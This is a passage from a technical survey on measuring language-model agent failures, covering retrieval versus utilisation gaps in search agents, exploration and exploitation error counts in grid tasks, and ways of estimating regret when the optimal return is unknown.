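The balance depends partly on the researchers' decision to count unfinished runs as failures. Without those runs, Kimi K2.6's share of retrieval gaps falls from 48.0% to 24.4%. Many of its unfinished runs had never found a marked document. For another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, the share falls from 56.9% to 39.0%.

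A document counts as found when it appears in the search results, even though the agent initially sees only an excerpt of up to 512 tokens. Some utilisation gaps may therefore arise because the agent never saw the crucial passage. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) records separately whether the target appeared in the results and whether the agent then opened it. Agents left many targets unopened, including some near the top of the results.

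Agents also lose information at both stages in other search tasks. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents looked for papers that could inspire new research. About half of the target papers never appeared in an agent's search results, and the agents dropped many of those they found. *ContextBench* (2026) reports that coding agents often retrieve relevant code at an intermediate step but don't use it in their final fix.

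#### Looking for the first mistake

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a very different conclusion in *SearchAuditor*, which analyzes 1,243 failed searches by eight open models. For each search, annotators identified the earliest decision that led to failure and assigned one root cause. Only 22.8% of failures came from never retrieving the decisive evidence. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers, for example by settling on one that matched only some of the clues.

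These labels don't show that the agents had the right answer in the other 77.2% of cases. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of all failures, and in 35.6% of those due to mishandled candidates. It may have appeared in different words in other cases, but an agent that settles on a wrong candidate early may also stop looking for the right one. Liang and colleagues would label the early choice as the cause, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues would record a retrieval gap if no marked document appeared.

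The selection of runs also over-represents failures to use information. Liang and colleagues kept only wrong answers for which annotators could identify the critical error from the log. Misreading a document leaves direct evidence there, but failing to find one may leave none.

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) also look for the first failure, but in tasks such as changing airline bookings and managing medical records. They break each task into steps and classify the first one that went wrong. An *exploration failure* means the agent didn't gather the information it needed, and an *exploitation failure* means it had the information but didn't use it correctly. A third category covers runs that exceeded their limit on turns or tokens.

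Exploration failures made up 27% to 30% of failures for each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. According to the text, exploitation failures are the majority in nearly all task types, but some of the percentages it gives conflict. For GPT-4.1's retail tasks, the percentages are 88% for exploitation failures and 45% for exceeding limits, although each failure belongs to only one category. The published counts for GPT-4.1 are 16 exploration failures, 25 exploitation failures and 12 runs that exceeded their limits.

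Exploitation failure is also a broad category. Only 14 of the 25 exploitation failures involved mishandling information returned by a tool, such as choosing the wrong item after a price comparison. The other 11 involved breaking rules or not following the user's instructions. Counting only those 14, GPT-4.1 failed to use information it had gathered slightly less often than it failed to gather it.

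### Why the studies disagree

The studies don't count the same things as a failure to find information, as the table shows.

| Study | What counts as a failure to find information | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues | The target never surfaces in the log | 70–92% for stronger models |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | The searches return no marked document | 48–64% |
| Song and colleagues | The first failed step was gathering information | 27–30% |
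| Liang and colleagues | Missing evidence was the root cause | 22.8% |

The tasks also differ. A customer-service agent often has a tool that returns the records it needs directly, while an agent searching thousands of documents first has to work out what to search for. So it is unsurprising that finding information causes a larger share of the failures in the GitHub task than in the tasks Song and colleagues studied.

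The results from solution injection also differ because the agent in the GitHub task is looking for the target and usually recognises it, whereas it isn't looking for a planted solution. Engländer and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to act on information they sought, but not to notice useful information they didn't expect. An agent could therefore do well in the GitHub task and still ignore a planted solution. Solution injection also makes the solution easy to find, so it can't measure how often agents fail to find useful information in ordinary work.

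The main cause of failure can also change when an agent searches more. Liang and colleagues found that missing evidence caused 29% to 33% of failures for the agents that made the fewest tool calls, but 16% to 19% for those that made the most. The agents that searched more were more likely to fail by mishandling candidates or ignoring conditions in the question. In the medical tasks, Song and colleagues changed the tools to show how many patient records the agent had not yet retrieved. This eliminated all ten of GPT-4.1's failures to find the necessary records, but four runs then failed because they exceeded their limits.

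## Counting exploration and exploitation errors in a sequence of moves

A planted solution tests whether an agent uses one particular discovery. In a long task, an agent discovers many useful things and must repeatedly decide whether to act on them or keep looking. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, check every move for both kinds of error. Their method requires neither an optimal policy for comparison nor access to the agent's internals.

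### A hidden map with hidden dependencies

The agent moves through a grid one cell at a time and has to complete a goal task. On entering a cell, it learns which directions are open and whether the cell contains a task. It completes a task by standing on the task's cell once the prerequisites are met. Some tasks require all of their prerequisites and others only one. Finding a task reveals which tasks come directly before and after it, but not where they are.

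The dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links in which no task can depend on itself, even indirectly. An agent often finds a task before the task's prerequisites are complete, so it must remember where the task was, notice when the prerequisites are done, and return. The tasks have random names such as D7UX so that a language model can't guess their order. The main experiment used four, six or eight tasks per map and allowed three moves for every open cell.

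A cell is *observed* once the agent has visited it, and *unobserved* if the agent has only been next to it. A task is *pending* if the agent has found it but not completed it, and its prerequisites are met. At each step, these facts determine which destinations are productive and what the agent must do.

| Situation | Productive destinations | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | Unobserved cells | Exploration |
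| The goal is pending | The goal's cell | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are pending, no unobserved cells remain | Cells of the pending tasks | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are pending, unobserved cells remain | Both kinds of cell | Either |

Park and colleagues allow either action in the last situation because a detour can be worthwhile. A seven-cell route back to a pending task that crosses five new cells may be better than a five-cell route through familiar ground. Deciding which is better would require knowledge of the map that the agent doesn't have.

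### Which moves count as errors

An evaluator applies four rules to each move, in this order:

1. A move that completes a pending task or enters an unobserved cell is progress and never an error.
2. Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any productive destination.
3. If there is only one productive destination, a move towards it is not an error.
4. If there are several, a move towards one of them is an error only if it raises the *stale score*.

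The last rule is necessary because an agent between two destinations gets closer to one of them whichever way it moves, so it could pace back and forth forever without breaking the second rule. The stale score measures repetition since the last progress:

$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

$$c_t = |E| - |V| + 1, \qquad e_t = \sum_{e \in E} \max\{m(e) - 2,\, 0\}, \qquad n_t = \sum_{v \in V} \max\{m(v) - 2,\, 0\}$$

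V is the set of cells the agent has been in since then, E is the set of links it has crossed between neighbouring cells, and m is the number of times it has used each one. The first term counts closed loops. Walking once around a block of four cells uses four links and four cells, which gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. The other two terms count every use of a link or cell beyond the second. The allowance of two for links comes from the theory of exploring unknown graphs, where an efficient explorer may need to go down a dead end and come back. Park and colleagues chose the same allowance for cells by analogy.

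#### One excused move and one error

An agent is in a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right. It has visited the first six and has just completed a task in cell 4. This makes a task it found earlier in cell 1 pending, but that task is not the goal. Cell 7 is unobserved, so the agent may go either way. It hesitates before continuing to the right.

| Move | Closer to | Crossings of this link | Visits to the cell entered | Stale score | Result |
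|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 5 | Cell 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No error |
| 5 → 4 | Cell 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Excused |
| 4 → 5 | Cell 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Error |
| 5 → 6 | Cell 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No error |
| 6 → 7 | – | – | – | Reset | Progress |

Turning back once is acceptable, since the agent may have changed which destination it will visit first. Crossing the same link a third time raises the stale score, so it counts as an error. The next move leaves the score unchanged and is not an error. Because the agent was free to explore or exploit, its one error counts towards both the exploration and exploitation totals.

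If the task in cell 1 were the goal, only exploitation would be allowed, so all three moves to the right within the explored part of the corridor would be exploitation errors, even without the stale score.

### Thirteen models on the same maps

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from early 2026 or earlier, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several smaller ones. Each model played 27 episodes with each of eight prompts. The exploration error is the number of errors divided by the number of moves for which exploration was required or allowed. The exploitation error is the corresponding fraction for exploitation.

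Models with lower exploration errors succeeded much more often. A straight line relating success to the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation between models (R² = 0.947). The fit for the exploitation error accounted for less than 1% (R² = 0.006).

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal in every episode. The fraction of exploration-only steps was similar for the two models in the first half of their episodes, but Gemini explored more after that. In one example, two equally short routes led to the goal, one through familiar cells and one through new cells. Claude took the familiar route and Gemini took the new one, and neither choice was a mistake because the routes were the same length.

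In 96 runs of GPT-4.1 on 32 maps, the exploration error also rose, as expected, when the map required more exploration. The exploitation error followed the demand for exploitation less clearly. Park and colleagues suggest that a few different moves early on can put an agent in quite different situations later. They also warn against ranking models by these error rates, because each agent's route determines how many moves are counted in the denominator.

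### Why exploitation errors hardly predict success

The weak relation partly follows from the design of the task. An agent can't use a task it hasn't found, and it can't reach the goal without completing the tasks that lead there. Park and colleagues note on their project page that agents that miss important tasks can still look as if they use what they know efficiently.

For example, in a smaller experiment with tasks based on cooking pasta, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 15% of 20 runs when the names were random, although its exploitation error was just 0.017. With meaningful names such as "Tomato Pasta", its success rate rose to 45% and its exploration error fell from 0.284 to 0.177, while its exploitation error rose slightly to 0.029. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, meaningful names cut the exploitation error from 0.091 to 0.015, but the success rate stayed at 25% because the model explored worse.

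The limit on moves probably weakens the relation further. Agents get three moves for every open cell, so one that takes a roundabout route back to a known task will often still arrive in time. But an agent that never finds a necessary task fails no matter how many moves it has left, and it can keep making exploration errors until the episode ends. On one of the larger maps, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had found seven of the eight tasks after 100 moves but still hadn't found the eighth after 228. Claude Opus 4.6 finished the same map in 102 moves.

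The R² of 0.006 therefore doesn't show that using information is unimportant or that these models do it well. Exploitation errors would probably matter more with a tighter limit or with all the tasks visible from the start.

### Giving the agent a record of its own discoveries

In the basic set-up, the agent has to find what it needs in the text of its earlier observations. Park and colleagues also tested a version in which a program added a summary to every prompt. The summary listed the visited cells, the cells known to be open but not yet visited, the blocked cells, and every task found so far, with its position, its prerequisites and whether it was ready to complete. The agent could have worked all of this out from what it had already seen.

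| Model | Version | Successful runs (of 27) | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Moves in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Basic | 14 | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | With summary | 24 | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Basic | 17 | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | With summary | 25 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |

The summary contained no new information, so these improvements are strong evidence that both models had been failing to use what they had observed. The exploration error fell by more than 80% for both models. An agent that wanders through familiar cells because it has lost track of where it has been makes an exploration error, but the cause is its failure to use information it already has. Exploration errors are therefore not the same as the exploration gap, which measures reward lost because the history lacks information.

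The earlier observations were still in the conversation. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general difficulty of relying on a full history, which discards nothing but requires the model to repeatedly recover the relevant facts from a growing text. *Theory of Space* (2026) tests models' beliefs about the layout of several rooms as they explore, and reports that these beliefs are unstable and that knowledge degrades over time.

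However, the summary also included some deductions. To report that a task was ready, the program had to combine the task's prerequisites with the list of completed tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from easier recall and how much from deductions the model no longer had to make. Giving one group of agents only the organised observations and another group the deductions as well would separate these effects.

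A prompt that encouraged exploration helped GPT-4.1 less than the summary did. According to the project page, the prompt raised success from 63% to 80% and lowered the exploration error from 0.123 to 0.099. The reductions in error can't be compared directly, because the starting error here is much lower than the 0.297 in the table, even though the starting success rate is the same.

#### Records in other tasks

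A list of untried options can also reduce repetition outside grids. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, had five language models choose which candidates to test in simulated laboratory experiments with noisy results. Three of the models spent most of their budget retesting the same candidates. A list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, and two of these models then made much better final choices on real protein data.

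The form of the record matters too. In *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), models had to identify handwritten digits by moving a small window across an image. The researchers compared several ways of recording what the models had seen, including written notes, grid maps and a combined picture, and none was consistently best. Updating the combined picture after every move could be less effective than assembling it once at the end. Toh and colleagues suggest that repeatedly seeing an incomplete picture may confuse the model.

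Agents can go in circles even when their past observations remain available. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on a 5 × 5 grid in which previously observed cells remained in memory. In 32.5% to 81.2% of the runs, the agent at some point alternated between the same two actions. In 34% to 58% of the states, the model chose a worse move although a probe could identify the better one from its activations. A probe shows only that the information was recoverable, but much of the circling was probably not caused by missing observations.

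### Does the count detect unused information?

An exploitation error directly indicates unused information only when exploitation is required. If a known task is unfinished and unobserved cells remain, an agent that keeps entering new cells makes no errors, even if it has forgotten the task. Its moves would look the same if it remembered the task and had decided to finish exploring first.

On a small map, this excuse lasts only until the agent has visited every cell. An agent that backtracks systematically can do that in fewer than two moves per cell, which leaves about a third of its allowance. After that, it must exploit what it has found, and an agent that has forgotten its pending tasks will start to make exploitation errors. In a large code base or on the web, there is almost always something new to open, so an agent could ignore a useful find indefinitely without making an exploitation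 error.

A similar loophole exists when the goal is pending. Park and colleagues intend to accept only exploitation at that point, but their error formula counts any move into an unobserved cell as progress, whatever its direction. In the corridor example with the goal in cell 1, the final step into cell 7 would not be an error, although it takes the agent as far from the goal as possible. The exception avoids penalizing an agent for taking a shortcut through unobserved cells, but it also means that an agent is not penalized for entering them while ignoring the goal.

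Errors made when either action is allowed count toward both rates, so a higher exploitation error doesn't necessarily mean that exploitation was the agent's weakness. Suppose an agent makes 40 moves with nothing pending, 40 when it may do either and 20 when it must exploit. If it makes eight errors, all when it may do either, its exploration error is 8/80 = 0.10 and its exploitation error is 8/60 = 0.13. The agent made no errors when it had to exploit, and its exploitation error is higher only because the denominator is smaller.

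An evaluator looking for unused information should therefore separately report the errors made when exploitation was required, as a fraction of the moves in those situations. For the example agent, this fraction would be 0/20. This is like calculating the interaction rate for planted solutions only among runs that discovered the solution. When the goal is pending, the evaluator should also count a step into a new cell as an error unless it could be part of a shorter route.

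That check should use only what the agent could know. Park and colleagues define distance as the shortest distance between two cells, but they don't specify whether the route can use cells the agent hasn't discovered. If it can, an agent returning to the goal by the only route it knows could get an exploitation error for missing a shortcut it has never seen.

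## When the best possible return is unknown or out of reach

Park and colleagues count faulty moves, which doesn't require an optimal policy but also doesn't show how much reward an agent lost. To measure lost reward, an evaluator needs a benchmark. A route-finding program can calculate both the full-information return R\* and the history-optimal return R_σ exactly in a small maze, but in most other tasks at least one of them is unknown.

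### Which measure needs which benchmark

The exploitation gap, R_σ − R, doesn't depend on R\*, so an evaluator can measure unused information without knowing what a fully informed agent could have earned. If an agent could earn 12 using the information in its history but earns 3, the gap is 9 whether the best possible return is 15 or 1,500.

The exploration gap does contain R\*, but its change between episodes doesn't, provided R\* stays the same. If the history-optimal return rises from 9 to 12, the gap shrinks by

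$$(R^{*} - 9) - (R^{*} - 12) = 3$$

R\* cancels out in the same way when an evaluator compares the exploration gaps of two agents in one environment.

| Quantity | Needs R\* | Needs R_σ |
|---|---|---|
| Regret against full information | Yes | No |
| Exploration gap | Yes | Yes |
| Change in the exploration gap, R\* constant | No | Yes, for both episodes |
| Difference between two agents' exploration gaps, same environment | No | Yes, for both agents |
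| Exploitation gap | No | Yes |
| Share of the history-optimal return earned | No | Yes |

Averaging over different environments can make R\* necessary again. For example, Grams and colleagues report averages as fractions of the highest possible reward, so even their average exploitation gap requires R\*.

An evaluator also needs R\* to tell whether an agent has finished exploring. If the history-optimal return has stopped rising, the agent may have found everything, or it may be stuck. In the Treasure Rooms, Gemma 2 (9B) reached 90% of its own highest history-optimal return after about 7% of its interactions, sooner than any other model, but it also ended with the lowest history-optimal return. o1-mini took about 28% of its interactions to reach 90% of its own highest, but its history-optimal return was more than twice as high as Gemma's.

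### How substitutes distort the two gaps

When an evaluator replaces an exact benchmark with an estimate, the direction of the error depends on which benchmark is wrong. An exploiter that falls short of R_σ by an amount d shifts d from the exploitation gap to the exploration gap, as with the language model in the oracle's place. If the evaluator also replaces R\* with the best return anyone has achieved so far, which falls short by an amount b, the measured gaps are

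$$\text{exploration: } (R^{*} - R_\sigma) + d - b \qquad\quad \text{exploitation: } (R_\sigma - R) - d$$

The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which R\* is 15, R_σ is 12 and the agent earns 3.

| Value used for R\* | Value used for R_σ | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (exact) | 12 (exact) | 3 | 9 |
| 15 (exact) | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 14 | 12 (exact) | 2 | 9 |
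| 11 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

A poor substitute for R\* does not change the exploitation gap, so an evaluator looking for unused information should put most of their effort into estimating R_σ. In the last row, the errors in R\* and R_σ cancel, so the exploration gap is correct by accident, but the exploitation gap is 4 too low.

The best return so far, used in place of R\*, has to come from other agents. In a deterministic environment that resets after each episode, a planner can repeat the agent's best episode, so R_σ is at least as high as any return the agent has earned. If the agent's own best return replaced R\*, the exploration gap could therefore never be positive. The agent in the example has never earned more than 9, so its gap would be 9 − 12 = −3.

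### When the planning problem is too large

Even with a complete history, finding the best plan may take too long. In the grid experiments, the planner had to choose which of the known rewards to collect, and in what order, within a limited number of steps. This is called the orienteering problem. Episodes ended after three rewards, so 10 known rewards gave at most 720 ordered choices of three, and 100 would give about 970,000. If an agent could collect 20 rewards in one episode, it could collect them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Good algorithms don't check every order, but no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly.

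Grams and colleagues acknowledge that optimal exploitation is intractable in many environments. They suggest that evaluators who know the whole environment can often define the oracle in advance, and that approximate planners should at least be consistent. They hope that future systems could learn by imitation to exploit a history.

Another option is to bound R_σ. The return of any workable plan based on the agent's history is a lower bound. Dropping a constraint gives an upper bound, such as the sum of the three largest known rewards, ignoring the distance between them. If these bounds are 11 and 14 and the agent earned 3, the exploitation gap is between 8 and 11.

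The lower limit is often enough to show that an agent left reward uncollected. If a simple program can use the agent's history to find a plan that earns more than the agent did, the agent missed reward, even if that plan is far from the best one. Linear regression provided this kind of evidence in Harris and Slivkins' text task. If the program finds no better plan, the evaluator learns little, because a better planner might have found one.

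### When rewards are random

In the earlier choice between a steady action that pays 4 and a risky one that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, a lucky agent had negative regret. The best policy is to take the risky action every time, which has an expected return of 50 over ten rounds. An agent that follows this policy earns more than 50 in about 38% of games. In the rest, it may appear to have made mistakes even though it played perfectly.

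A benchmark that uses hindsight makes this worse. An oracle that sees each round's result in advance would take the risky action when it yields 10 and the steady action otherwise. It would average 7 per round, or 70 in total. The agent with the best policy falls 20 short of this oracle on average, and no amount of learning could close that gap because it comes from luck.

Comparing expected returns solves this problem. An evaluator who knows the odds can score each action by its average payoff, as the standard regret formula for bandits does, and the perfect agent's regret is then exactly zero. Otherwise, the evaluator has to average the results of many games. The total has a standard deviation of about 16 points between games, so reducing the standard error of the average to 1 point takes about 250 games.

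Expected returns still leave a problem when an agent's history is misleading. Suppose an agent has tried the risky action three times and received 0 each time. If every win rate was equally likely at the start, the chance of a win on the next try is now one in five, and the risky action has an expected payoff of 2. An agent with one choice left would therefore make the best use of this history by taking the steady action. But an agent that ignores its history and takes the risky action will earn 5 on average, since the true odds haven't changed. Its exploitation gap is 4 − 5 = −1 under the true odds and 4 − 2 = 2 under the odds estimated from its history. The second figure is the right one for detecting unused information, but it depends on the assumption that all win rates were equally likely at the start.

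### Regret that no learner can avoid

Regret against full information includes losses that even the best learner can't avoid, such as the 3 points in the ten-round game with the sealed option. When rewards are noisy, these losses keep growing, because a learner can never be completely sure which arm is best.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how fast they must grow. Their result covers consistent learners, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds T, whatever the arms pay. This condition is necessary because an agent that always chooses arm 1 has no regret at all when arm 1 happens to be best. For arms that pay 1 or 0, the result is

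$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{a:\,\mu_a<\mu^{*}} \frac{\mu^{*}-\mu_a}{\text{KL}(\mu_a,\mu^{*})}$$

where μ_a is the win rate of arm a, μ\* is the best win rate, and KL measures how easily data from an arm with the first win rate can be told apart from data with the second. The closer the two rates are, the more tries the learner needs.

In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandit, one arm won with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. Each inferior arm contributes the gap in win probability divided by KL(0.4, 0.6), which is 0.2/0.081, or about 2.5, and the four together contribute about 9.9. In the long run, a consistent learner's regret over T rounds must therefore grow at least as fast as 9.9 ln T. At a million rounds, 9.9 ln T is about 136, while choosing at random gives a regret of 160,000.

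At 500 rounds, the length of their longer games, the expression is 61 and random choice gives 80. But the theorem applies only as T grows without limit, so 61 isn't a minimum for a 500-round game. For short games, an evaluator gets a better reference by running a good algorithm on the same bandits, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did with Thompson sampling.

For more general problems, theorists usually have a lower bound on regret and an upper bound that some algorithm can guarantee, and the two may be far apart. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) describes a leading general result in which the bounds differ by the logarithm of the number of possible models of the environment. The lower bound reflects only how hard it is to explore and decide, while the upper bound also includes how hard it is to identify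 the right model. If an agent's regret lies between the two, the theory doesn't show whether a better learner could have avoided it.

### The best use of a history depends on the prior

A Bayes-optimal benchmark leaves no such gap, but its value can depend heavily on the prior. Let p be the prior probability that the sealed option pays 10. Trying it in the first of ten rounds and then choosing the better option gives an expected total of

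$$10p + 9(5 + 5p) = 45 + 55p$$

Never trying it gives 50, so a try is worthwhile only if p is more than 1/11. The never-try agent behaves the same way whether p is 0.4, 0.1 or 0.05, but its regret against the Bayes-optimal agent is 17 in the first case, 0.5 in the second and zero in the third.

Leike and Hutter (2015) study an extreme case of this problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI is a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal for a prior covering every computable environment. The prior favours simple environments, but which ones count as simple depends on the programming language used to describe them. Leike and Hutter show that for almost any policy, some language produces a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects some reward from doing so. The prior assigns a high probability to worlds where any departure from the policy ends all future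 reward. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy and never gets the evidence that would correct the prior.

An evaluator who generates the test environments can take the prior from the generator. Lidayan and colleagues similarly interpret the prior as the range of environments an agent will face, such as a family of mazes or a set of arcade games. The benchmark is then well defined, but it may still be unfair to an agent that doesn't know how the evaluator generated the environments. One solution, used in Ding and colleagues' experiment with boxes, is to put the probabilities in the prompt.

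Tests for unused information can often avoid the problem, since the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent makes one last choice between an arm known to win 60% of the time and another that has won three times and lost once. If the agent starts by treating all win rates as equally likely, the second arm's chance of winning is 67%, so it is the better choice. If the agent starts with a strong expectation of about one half, equivalent to having seen 50 wins and 50 losses, the second arm's chance is 51% and the first arm is better. After 300 wins and 100 losses, the two priors give 75% and 70%, so both favour the second arm. An agent that still chooses the first arm is failing to use its history under either prior. An evaluator can therefore calculate the best choice under several reasonable priors and count only the cases where every prior gives the same choice.

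### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

Comparing a learning agent with one that already knows the environment is especially unfair when a single mistake is permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two identical doors and can't go back. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 10 in each of ten rounds, and the other leads to a room that gives nothing. An agent that knew which door was which would get 100, while one that didn't would get 50 on average, however intelligent it was.

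The history-based split can misclassify this loss. Once the agent has entered the wrong room, its history shows that the other door was right. An oracle that uses this history to plan from the start would earn 100, so the agent's exploitation gap is 100. But the agent learned this too late to use it. A language-model agent can face the same problem if it deletes a file and then learns from an error message that it needed the file.

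The evaluator can avoid this by calculating the best return from the agent's current position onwards. After the wrong door closes, that return is zero and so is the gap. Lidayan and colleagues' formula for assigning losses to individual rounds works this way. It assigns no loss to the first choice of door, because both doors had the same expected value when the agent chose. But if the agent meets the same doors in a new episode and picks the wrong one again, it has failed to use its history and loses the full 100.

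Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, deal with a related problem in training. In their test case, a mouse must find cheese in a maze, and they measure its regret against the best policy for that maze. If the agent can see the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal in every maze. If it can see only part, even the best single policy may have some regret, and their guarantee has to allow for this minimum. With the two doors, a policy that always goes left has a regret of either 0 or 100. Choosing at random gives an expected regret of 50 whichever door is right, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

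### Tasks with no known maximum

Some tasks have no stated upper limit on performance. Lu and colleagues note that methods that minimise an error usually have a natural target of zero, whereas a reinforcement learning agent tries to keep improving without being told how good its performance could become. They define the optimal value as the least upper bound (supremum) on the expected return of all policies over a fixed number of steps. This value exists if the reward in each step has a limit, but the definition gives no practical way to calculate it for a task such as making a program run as fast as possible.

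In such tasks, the usual substitute for R\* is the best result so far. Suppose an agent cuts a program's running time from 100 seconds to 60. Its logs also contain a successful test of a 50-second version that it didn't submit. If the best known time is 40 seconds, the exploration gap appears to be 10 seconds. If someone later gets the time down to 25 seconds, the gap grows to 25 seconds, although the agent has done nothing different.

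The exploitation gap is at least 10 seconds in both cases, since the agent could have submitted the faster version. It may be larger, because the logs might contain several improvements that would work better together. An evaluator can therefore find unused information in an open-ended task by checking the agent's history for results better than its final answer.

### A second agent as the reference

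Researchers who generate training environments automatically also need to estimate regret without knowing R\*. A program builds levels, such as mazes, and tries to pick those where the agent in training has high regret, which are solvable levels that the agent hasn't mastered. Calculating this regret exactly would require the best policy for every new level.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced the best policy with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains both agents on the same levels and estimates the first agent's regret as

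$$\text{second agent's best return} - \text{first agent's average return}$$

over several attempts at a level. If the maze is impossible, both agents fail and the estimate is zero, so the program gains nothing by building impossible mazes. In one difficult test maze, agents trained this way succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained on levels designed only to make them fail and none for agents trained on random levels.

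This success shows that the estimate was useful for training, but it could still be far from the true regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that the first agent achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the second agent and the level builder together make the best possible response to it. They note that training may not converge. Until it does, the second agent is still learning and may fall short of the best possible return. If both agents fail a solvable maze, for example, the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret is at its maximum.

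Taking the second agent's best attempt reduces this error but makes the estimate sensitive to luck. Suppose success gives a return of 1 and failure 0, and each agent succeeds in half its attempts at a maze that a perfect agent would always solve. The first agent's true regret is 0.5, but comparing the two agents' average returns gives an estimate of zero. Using the best of four attempts by the second agent gives 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44 on average, which is much closer. But if success depends entirely on a coin toss, even a perfect agent would succeed only half the time, so the true regret is zero while the estimate still averages 0.44.

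An evaluator who uses a second agent to measure unused information must give it the first agent's history, as in the crossed design with explorers and exploiters. The second agent must also have no other relevant knowledge. If it recognises the game from its training, for example, it may earn more than any agent could from that history alone.

#### Estimates from the agent's own record

Later methods mostly dropped the second agent and estimated regret from the agent's own attempts. Two scores became common. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) subtracts the return the agent predicts at each step from the highest return it has achieved on the level, then averages the differences. Positive Value Loss (PVL) averages how much better the agent does than it predicted, counting any step where it does worse as zero.

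MaxMC uses the best return so far in place of R\*, so it has the bias described above. Suppose an agent solves a solvable level 5% of the time and predicts this rate correctly. Its true regret is 0.95. After ten attempts, there is a 60% chance that it has never succeeded. Its best return is then 0, and the score at the start of the level is −0.05. MaxMC is therefore most likely to underestimate regret on the hardest solvable levels.

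Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both scores on a simulated robot navigating to a goal. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. Neither score reliably identified the levels the robot solved only sometimes. MaxMC rose slightly with the robot's success rate, although true regret on solvable levels falls as success rises. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicted its returns poorly because it could sense only its immediate surroundings.

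The levels that these methods stored for further training were also easy. On average, the agents already solved 84% to 97% of them. If a level is solvable and pays 1 for success, regret is one minus the success rate, so these figures correspond to an average regret of 0.03 to 0.16. An agent trained with Rutherford and colleagues' own method solved 69% of the randomly generated levels it sampled. The comparison is rough because the agents differed, but it suggests that selecting levels by score produced easier levels than random sampling would.

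Rutherford and colleagues scored each level's regret as one minus the agent's true success rate. When all the levels were solvable, training on high-regret levels matched their own method, which selects levels that the agent solves about half the time. When they included impossible levels, training on the same score did badly. The score equals regret only if a perfect agent would always succeed, so it is highest on impossible levels, where the true regret is zero. The experiments covered only deterministic pass-or-fail tasks and did not test PAIRED's second agent.

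#### A lower limit on regret

*TRACED* (2025) starts from the same difficulty, that the optimal policy is unknown in complex environments, and lists other signals that researchers have used to choose levels, such as how uncertain the agent is about its next action. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose an estimate that doesn't require the agent to have had a good attempt. In a deterministic level, someone could repeat the agent's moves up to any point and then continue with the agent's usual policy. The optimal return must be at least as high as the best result available this way:

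$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_t\left[\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\right] - V(s_0)$$

Here r_k is the reward at step k, γ is the discount factor, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under the agent's current policy. Suppose the expected return is 0.2 at the start of a maze, and the agent wanders into a corridor where it is 0.9, then turns back and fails. Ignoring discounting, the agent's regret is at least 0.7, even though it has never reached the goal in that maze.

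The same reasoning could help detect unused information. The agent's history contains the route to the corridor, so a planner with that history and the agent's usual policy could expect 0.9 on the next attempt. If the agent keeps expecting only 0.2 from the start, it is making poor use of what it found.

The limit holds only if V is correct. The agent learns an estimate of V, and if the corridor is really worth 0.1, the supposed minimum regret of 0.7 is wrong. Mead and colleagues' final score, Maximised Negative Advantage, combines estimates over different numbers of steps to limit such errors. They report that it trains better agents than MaxMC and PVL do, which is indirect evidence about how well it tracks regret. To avoid rewarding impossible levels, they also set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. A solvable maze that the agent cannot yet solve therefore scores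 zero, as it does in PAIRED when both agents fail.
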